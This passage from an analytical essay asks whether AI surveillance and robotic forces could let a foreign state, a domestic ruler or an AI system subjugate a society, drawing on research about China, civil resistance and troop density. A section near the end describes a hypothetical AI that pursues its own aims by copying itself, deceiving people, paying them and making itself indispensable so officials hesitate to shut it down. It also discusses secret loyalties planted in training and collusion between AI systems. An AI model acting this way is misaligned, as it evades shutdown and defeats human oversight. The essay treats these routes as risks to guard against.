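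Even with full internet access, roughly three-quarters of the Syrian government's killings were untargeted, so it either lacked the information to be more selective or did not want to be. Iran's government also shut down the internet during its crackdown in January 2026. A government that wants to clear the streets quickly may care more about stopping people from communicating than about reading what they write.

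### Facial recognition and protest in China

China offers better evidence on whether surveillance makes people less likely to protest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest with records of government purchases of facial-recognition software. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million procurement contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

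Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after local unrest. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. This makes it hard to judge the technology by comparing places, because those with the most of it are also those where the police expect trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest. In simplified form, they estimated

Unrest = a + b·W + c·(W × A) + other factors

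W measures how favourable the weather is to protest, and A is the amount of AI the local police had acquired by the previous quarter. Beraja and colleagues found that b is positive and c is negative, which means that favourable weather increases unrest, but by less where the police have more AI. They found no such effect for AI bought by other parts of local government, so differences in wealth or technical advancement between places do not seem to explain the result. Past unrest by itself also did not make a place less responsive to the weather.

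The study is good evidence that facial recognition helps prevent protests. It does not show that people became more content, and some may have moved their complaints elsewhere. The unrest data come from a database of news reports, so if the same places also became better at keeping protests out of the news, the true effect on protests would be smaller than the study estimates. Beraja and colleagues say their results do not mean China's political stability is mainly due to AI.

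Police forces that acquired more surveillance technology later hired fewer officers and gave a larger share of jobs to skilled desk staff, so the technology seems to have replaced some police work on the street. It also helped its suppliers. Within two years of a first contract from police in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent, and such contracts tripled the likelihood that a firm began exporting. One government's demand can therefore improve the tools and make them more available to others.

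### What digital surveillance replaced

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu argues that a government unable to identify its determined opponents may fund services for the whole population in the hope of preventing a revolt. If surveillance identifies those opponents, the government can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

Xu tested this by comparing how Chinese counties changed after introducing digital surveillance systems with how other counties changed over the same period (a difference-in-differences design). After introducing the systems, county governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. The result would be misleading if counties adopted the systems just as they were becoming more repressive for other reasons.

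The study measures what governments did, so more arrests could mean that the police had found existing opponents or that they had begun arresting people they would once have ignored. Either would be repression, but only the first would show that the police had become better at identifying opponents. The finding on public goods also suggests a risk for the ruler if surveillance later fails, because people will have had fewer benefits from the regime and less reason to defend it.

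Surveillance has not made protest impossible in China. In November 2022 crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns, and some called for Xi Jinping to resign. Police traced many participants afterwards, partly through their phones. But the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Fear of more unrest was probably only one reason, since the virus was already spreading out of control.

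### Does AI remove the information problem?

The strongest argument that AI changes repression is that it could let a government identify its opponents in places it does not control. People there may not dare to talk to its soldiers without protection from rebels, but the government could still use cameras and intercepted phone calls. Software can also search far more recordings and messages than human analysts could, so the police would not have to choose in advance whom to watch.

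Surveillance has limits. Cameras need electricity, maintenance and guards, so they are easiest to use where the government is already in charge. Phones can be monitored from farther away, and Israel had extensive access to Gaza's network. But intercepted data record what people do and say, and people who know they are being watched may hide what they think. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts argue that censorship and self-censorship also distort the data used to train an autocrat's AI.

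Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay make a more general objection in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They argue that AI makes prediction easier, meaning the use of available data to fill in missing information. But a decision also requires judgement about which goals matter and how bad each kind of mistake would be. As prediction becomes easier, good data and judgement become more valuable, and an enemy has more reason to corrupt the data or create situations that are hard to judge.

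Suppose software estimates a 90 percent chance that a building contains an enemy commander and a 10 percent chance that it is full of civilians. An officer who values killing the commander at 10 points and counts the civilian deaths as a loss of 50 will attack, because 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If the officer counts those deaths as a loss of 200, the result is −11, and the officer will not attack. The prediction is the same in both cases, and a more accurate model would not determine which value the officer should use.

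Goldfarb and Lindsay warn against "premature automation", which happens when an organisation has a clear goal but poor data. Minab may be an example, depending on how much Maven contributed. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) similarly argues that the technology used in that war does not reduce the need for human judgement.

Their argument is less reassuring about domestic repression than about war. They expect AI to work best when data are plentiful and the task is clear, and a government that issues identity cards and owns the cameras can come close to those conditions. Identifying who attended a protest, for example, is a narrow task. The Chinese evidence suggests that doing so deters some people, even if the police sometimes arrest the wrong person. A ruler who cares little about false arrests can tolerate a much higher false-alarm rate than an army trying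 to spare civilians.

AI is much less suited to forcing another government to change its policy. Software can learn what a missile launcher looks like from thousands of images, but Pape found only 40 cases of coercion by strategic air power in three-quarters of a century. Scholars still disagree about why some of those governments gave in. These cases provide very little data for predicting which strike, if any, would make Iran's leaders accept a deal.

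## Could an actor with AI and robotic forces subjugate a society?

Surveillance software can give a ruler a list of opponents, but somebody still has to arrest them. Police officers and soldiers have always done that work, and they expect pay, have families in the population and can refuse orders. If robots could make the arrests, rulers would be free of a weakness that even the most brutal governments have had.

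### Why rulers have needed people

The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of power on this weakness in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that a ruler depends on other people for six sources of power: authority, the number of people who obey, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. Even the ability to punish depends on obedience, because a ruler cannot carry out a threat to shoot strikers if the soldiers will not fire. Sharp concluded that a ruler loses power when enough people stop cooperating and persist despite the punishment.

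In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as Germany's chancellor. The army would not fire on them, and the elected government fled. But workers went on a general strike, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up after four days.

Norwegian teachers had a narrower success in 1942. Vidkun Quisling, who headed the government under German occupation, ordered them to join a fascist union, and most of them refused. The police arrested about a thousand and sent some to forced labour in the Arctic, but Quisling dropped the plan. The occupation itself lasted until Germany lost the war.

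It is harder to stop cooperating than Sharp's theory implies. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman showed that Nazi Germany extracted a lot of wealth from occupied western Europe. French officials and factory workers mostly stayed at their posts. Germany needed them, but they had little leverage unless they could act together, and anyone who tried to organise the others risked death.

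The theory also assumes that the ruler wants something from the people who refuse. Myanmar's army wanted the Rohingya gone, so a Rohingya strike would not have hurt it much. The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung thought people in this position need allies among those the oppressor does depend on.

### Civil resistance and defecting soldiers

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tested Sharp's ideas in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for violent ones. The advantage was large in campaigns against a country's own government but slight in campaigns over territory, including those against foreign occupiers.

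Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolent campaigns do better because they attract more people. A larger crowd is more likely to include relatives and neighbours of the police. When protesters stormed the Serbian parliament in October 2000, most officers held their fire, and some later said they had thought their own children might be there. Security forces defected in about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns, though some may have defected only because the ruler was already falling.

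A few refusals are not enough to stop a crackdown. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the Tiananmen Square protesters. The Communist Party replaced him, and the army killed at least hundreds of people. Rulers can also recruit soldiers and police who have few ties to the protesters. Bahrain's monarchy had recruited many of its police from abroad before the 2011 protests, and it brought in Saudi troops to help contain the unrest.

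Chenoweth once observed that no campaign had failed after 3.5 percent of the population joined its largest event. Later research found two exceptions, one of which was Bahrain. Iran may be another. More than 3.5 percent of its population, or about 3.2 million people, may have joined the protests of January 2026, but over several days, so the largest event may have fallen below that threshold.

Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful. By Chenoweth's count in 2020, about 65 percent succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 percent after 2010. Only about 8 percent of violent campaigns succeeded after 2010. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns fell from 2.7 to 1.3 percent of the population, and governments learned to divide movements and watch them online. The decline began before most police forces had much AI, so AI cannot be the main cause.

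The original comparison also left out nonviolent campaigns with fewer than a thousand participants, so it misses protests that the police crushed at the start. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) found that many supposedly nonviolent movements for democracy also involved riots and attacks on police stations. These criticisms cast doubt on the 53 percent figure, but less on the claim that rulers are in danger when their own forces stop obeying.

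### Twenty troops per thousand people

A loyal force also has to be big enough. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, Quinlivan (1995) argued that the force's size should depend on the number of inhabitants rather than the number of rebels, because most of the work is guarding and controlling people where they live. He compared the combined number of soldiers and police with the size of the population in several past operations.

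| Case | Security forces | Population | Per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, after October 1945 | One for every 450 Germans | – | 2.2 |
| Indian Punjab, early 1990s | 115,000 | 20.2 million | 5.7 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | 111,000 | 5.5 million | 20 |
| Northern Ireland | 32,000 | 1.6 million | 20 |

The last two cases became the source of a rule that an occupier needs 20 security personnel per 1,000 people. For a country of 90 million, about the size of Iran, that gives

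90,000,000 × 20 / 1,000 = 1,800,000

The whole active American military has about 1.3 million people. Soldiers also need time at home. In Quinlivan's calculations, they get a year between six-month tours if a third of the force is abroad at any time, so keeping 1.8 million in place would take a force of 5.4 million.

The rule is much less reliable than the arithmetic. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and did not say that 20 per 1,000 residents would guarantee success. According to the foreword to McGrath's *Troop Density*, the figure rests on questionable assumptions. The US Army's counterinsurgency manual endorsed the figure in 2006, during the Iraq war, but the next edition dropped it (Woodford, *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, 2016).

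Larger studies disagree about how much troop numbers matter. Woodford describes one by the Institute for Defense Analyses that linked 20 to 25 troops per 1,000 people to a success rate of 50 to 60 percent, and more than 40 per 1,000 to a rate above 75 percent. Jeffrey Friedman studied 173 insurgencies and found a much weaker relationship. In his model, going from 5 to 80 troops per 1,000 people raised the chance of success by less than 15 percent. Governments may send more troops to harder wars, which would hide some of the benefit of larger forces.

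The size of the force needed also varies with its purpose. Occupying Germany after 1945 took few constables because its government had surrendered and hardly anyone fought on, while Russia had about 80 soldiers per 1,000 people in Chechnya. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that foreign armies need more troops per inhabitant than governments fighting at home, and that foreign armies relying on coercion need more than those trying to win people over. 1.8 million is therefore a reasonable order of magnitude for a foreign conqueror, but not a threshold.

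Friedman found that sixteen times as many soldiers made only a modest difference, so an occupier could build a great many robots and still fail. To do better than past armies, the robots would need some advantage besides numbers, such as better information or complete obedience.

### How AI could end the dependence on people

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made an early version of this argument in his 2021 essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* States have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy has been common for only the last two hundred. He draws on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which elites share power when they have less to fear from voters and more to fear from revolt. Industrialization gave elites less to fear from voters, because factories are harder to divide up than estates and their owners benefit from educated workers. It also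 gave them more to fear from revolt, because crowds in cities can threaten a government.

Automation could reverse those conditions. If machines did nearly all the work, strikes would put little pressure on elites, and schools would no longer make elites richer. Many people might live on welfare payments, so elites would have more to lose from voters who wanted larger ones. If machines could also suppress protests, elites would have little reason to make concessions. Garfinkel acknowledges that this is uncertain. Two centuries of democracy are too short a record to judge whether it will last, so his economic argument deserves more weight than the historical trend.

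*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, so officials have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. As AI takes over more of this work, that reason weakens, even if no law changes. This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies and armies automate to keep up with their rivals.

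Oil-rich governments can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much, so they may have less need to listen to them. The evidence is mixed, however. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that rising oil income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway, for example, stayed democratic after it found oil. But oil states still needed human soldiers and officials, so they are a weak test of what happens when a government needs neither.

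*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. But a country where most people had lost their incomes might struggle to pay for the next generation of machines, or become too unstable to build them.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state or company could openly deploy AI systems that obey no one else. Someone with access to the training process could give systems a secret loyalty that persists after the army or civil service adopts them. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

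Earlier coup plotters needed the cooperation of many people, each of whom could refuse or warn others. Suppose an order has to pass through 100 people, each with a 99 percent chance of obeying, and any one of them can stop it. The chance that it gets through is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. With only five people, it is 95 percent. Real refusals are less decisive, because a ruler can replace people who refuse, as China's leaders replaced Xu. They also aren't independent, because soldiers watch what other soldiers do.

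If every robot in an army ran on the same AI model, and that model reliably rejected illegal orders, the whole army would refuse them, but it would obey if somebody removed the safeguard. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend training military AI to follow the law, checking it for hidden loyalties and making sure that no single person controls it. These safeguards seem worth having even if the chance of a coup is small, because adding them after an army has bought the robots would require the consent of whoever controls the robots.

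### What military robots have done so far

Robots have begun to take ground in war. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only ground robots and drones. In July 2025 another brigade said it had captured a position and several Russian soldiers the same way. People steered the machines by remote control. Ukraine used most of its ground robots for other tasks, such as carrying ammunition, laying mines and bringing back the wounded.

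Small drones have become more autonomous. Many can lock on to a target and steer themselves for the last few hundred metres, so jamming the pilot's signal no longer protects the target. They are less reliable at finding targets, because camouflage still hides many.

Armies will probably be able to automate killing long before they can automate government. To clear a square, a machine only has to recognise people and shoot. Ruling a town requires police work such as searching flats, questioning witnesses, guarding prisoners and working out who started a fight. Russia has huge numbers of drones but still governs occupied Ukraine with soldiers, police, local collaborators and informers. The United States and Israel had advanced AI targeting in 2026 but sent no robotic force to take Tehran.

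Robots also need people to run and repair them. The number of people an occupier still needs is roughly

N = 1,800,000 × [(1 − a) + a·m]

Here a is the share of posts that machines fill, and m is the number of human operators, mechanics and guards supporting each of those posts. The values below are invented.

| Posts filled by machines | People behind each such post | People needed |
|---|---|---|
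| None | – | 1,800,000 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1,125,000 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 720,000 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 517,500 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 175,500 |

Once machines fill most posts, cutting support staff reduces the number of people an occupier needs by more than automating the remaining posts does. Automating 95 percent of posts instead of 80 percent reduces that number by about 200,000, and cutting support staff from 0.25 to 0.05 people per post reduces it by another 340,000. An occupier that still needs half a million people has a large army by most standards, and some of those people can refuse orders or sabotage the machines.

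### Which limits bind which actor?

How much of this matters depends on who is trying to rule. The table assumes that robots are capable but the economy still needs human workers.

| Limit | Foreign state | Domestic ruler | AI system acting for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Intercepted data, few local contacts | Identity, tax and phone records | Whatever the systems it can enter contain |
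| Manpower | Needs crews and guards for its robots | Already has police, whom robots could supplement | Needs people to act for it until it controls robots |
| Loyalty | Its soldiers rarely know the population, but local officials can refuse | Fewer people who can refuse | Human helpers may turn on it, and copies may not cooperate |
| Production | Factories are safe at home | Workers are among the people it rules | Depends on human industry |
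| Supply | Long routes through hostile territory | Short routes, but often imported parts | Electricity and cooling for data centres |
| Outside rivals | Can arm the resistance or retaliate | Can impose sanctions but seldom invade | Could include most governments, if they notice |

### A foreign state

Robots would help a foreign conqueror most by reducing its own casualties. The United States left Vietnam partly because Americans were tired of losing soldiers there. A government that loses only machines could stay longer, and the people under occupation would have less reason to think they could outlast it.

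Local knowledge would be harder to replace. Intercepted calls and automatic translation could supply some of what Russia's Chechen militiamen knew about their neighbours, but the Kadyrovs also gave rebels someone to surrender to. A foreign state could promise an amnesty through its machines, but the promise would work only if people believed it.

The conqueror would also have to protect the robots' charging points, spare parts and communications from a resistance movement. Drones are cheap enough that a neighbouring state could supply the resistance with thousands of them. In Ukraine, drones have helped the smaller army slow down the larger one, so automation does not necessarily favour the invader. A country with nuclear weapons could also threaten the conqueror's own cities, however many robots the conqueror deployed.

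A foreign state that wanted only territory or minerals would face fewer of these limits. It could drive people out and bring in its own workers or machines. That would be brute force, and its success would depend on military strength and on whether outside powers intervened.

### A domestic ruler

A domestic ruler already has most of what an invader lacks. The government issues identity cards, commands the police and can legally buy robots, citing crime or a foreign threat. Evidence from China suggests that facial recognition already helps prevent protests. Iran's security forces stayed loyal through both a popular uprising and a bombing campaign, so some rulers can keep control without robots. A ruler less sure of his police could use robots to carry out orders that the police might refuse.

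AI could also make obedience last longer. Obedience won by repression tends to end when the police state behind it weakens, as it did in Ukraine long after Stalin's famine. Police states have been expensive, and they have decayed when the money ran out or the officers lost faith in the cause. Replacing officers with software would remove the risk that they lose faith, and the software may become cheap enough for a poor government to maintain.

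A ruler who wants to control a society with AI and robotic forces is most vulnerable while building them. Engineers have to install the systems, officers have to accept them, and both can see what they are for. Generals who expect robots to replace them have a reason to move against the ruler before that happens. A legislature or court that can still block the purchases may be able to prevent a robotic force that mass protest could not remove ten years later.

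After that, the economy is probably the main limit. A ruler can force people to dig canals under guard, but forcing them to design good software is much harder because the guard cannot tell whether they are trying. Terror also drives skilled people abroad. Liberman's evidence suggests that this limit is weaker than it sounds, since skilled workers in occupied Europe produced plenty for a regime they hated. The limit would disappear if AI could do their jobs.

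### An AI system acting for itself

An AI system pursuing its own aims, rather than aims a person had chosen for it, would not need loyal soldiers as a dictator does, but it would begin without territory, police or factories. It would depend on people to maintain power stations and to make its chips, which come from a long supply chain that runs through a few highly specialised companies. If it killed or alienated those people before machines could replace them, it would eventually stop working.

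People could also use brute force against the AI system, which would not depend on frightening it. Large data centres are immobile, easy to spot and dependent on electricity, so governments could cut the power or bomb the buildings. This would fail if nobody realised in time that the system was hostile, or if it had copied itself to many places. Destroying one copy might achieve even less than killing a leader did in Iran, where the government survived.

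A patient AI system would therefore have good reason to avoid force at first. It could pay people, give useful advice, deceive them or make itself hard to do without. If hospitals, banks and armies relied on it, switching it off could kill people, so officials would hesitate. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control this way even if no AI system sought power, because each organisation would hand over decisions for its own reasons.

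AI systems belonging to rival companies and governments might limit such an actor, for instance by detecting an attempt to take control. This safeguard works only if those systems do what their owners want. Systems with the same training might share the same flaw or have reason to cooperate with each other.

### Does the failure of bombing show that an AI-equipped conqueror would fail?

Bombing has a poor record of making governments give in, and a worse record of replacing them. An AI-equipped conqueror would probably fail too if it relied mainly on air strikes, because even accurate bombs would leave the police and militia in control of the streets, as they did in Iran.

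A robotic army could occupy the streets, so the record of occupations and counterinsurgency would matter more than the evidence on air power alone. That record is more varied. Germany and Japan obeyed after surrendering, and Chechnya submitted under a local strongman, but Myanmar's army has lost control of large areas despite great brutality. A conqueror with troops everywhere and no fear of losses would also have nearly a monopoly of force, a situation Pape excluded from his cases.

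Sceptics can reply that past enthusiasts for air power were also sure that a new machine had made the enemy's will irrelevant. In all these wars, people resisted because they did not believe that submission would keep them safe, and soldiers struck the wrong targets because they did not know who had done what. Robots do not make a promise of safety more believable. If anything, a ruler who no longer needs people's work has less reason to keep such a promise, and people who understand this may fight harder.

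The best answer to the sceptics is that history contains no test of the change that worries Garfinkel and Kulveit. Every air campaign that Pape or Horowitz and Reiter studied, and every occupation that followed one, depended on human crews, workers and officials. Because that dependence never varied, comparing these cases cannot show how much it mattered. Even if every one of these conquerors had failed, we would learn little about one who did not need people.

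How far the historical evidence applies therefore depends on what the actor needs. It applies most to a ruler who wants a working society, with people who teach, repair things and invent, because that ruler still has to make obedience worthwhile for them.

Whether a society submits matters much less to an actor willing to kill or expel everyone. Governments have committed genocide with rifles and machetes, so AI is not necessary. Nuclear states could already destroy a whole society without sending in soldiers, and fear of retaliation is one reason they have not. But a nuclear attack would also destroy much of what a conqueror might want. Robots that could kill people without damaging factories would avoid that problem, and an automated economy would make up for the lost labour. The remaining limits would be outside rivals, the victims' means of defence and the actor's own scruples.

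The record of bombing and massacre is least useful for understanding power gained without force. Sharp's remedy, withdrawing cooperation, works only while somebody needs that cooperation. People usually know when to resist an invasion or a coup. If machines take over their work one job at a time, they get no ultimatum to reject, and by the time they want to strike, their labour may be worth too little for a strike to be effective.
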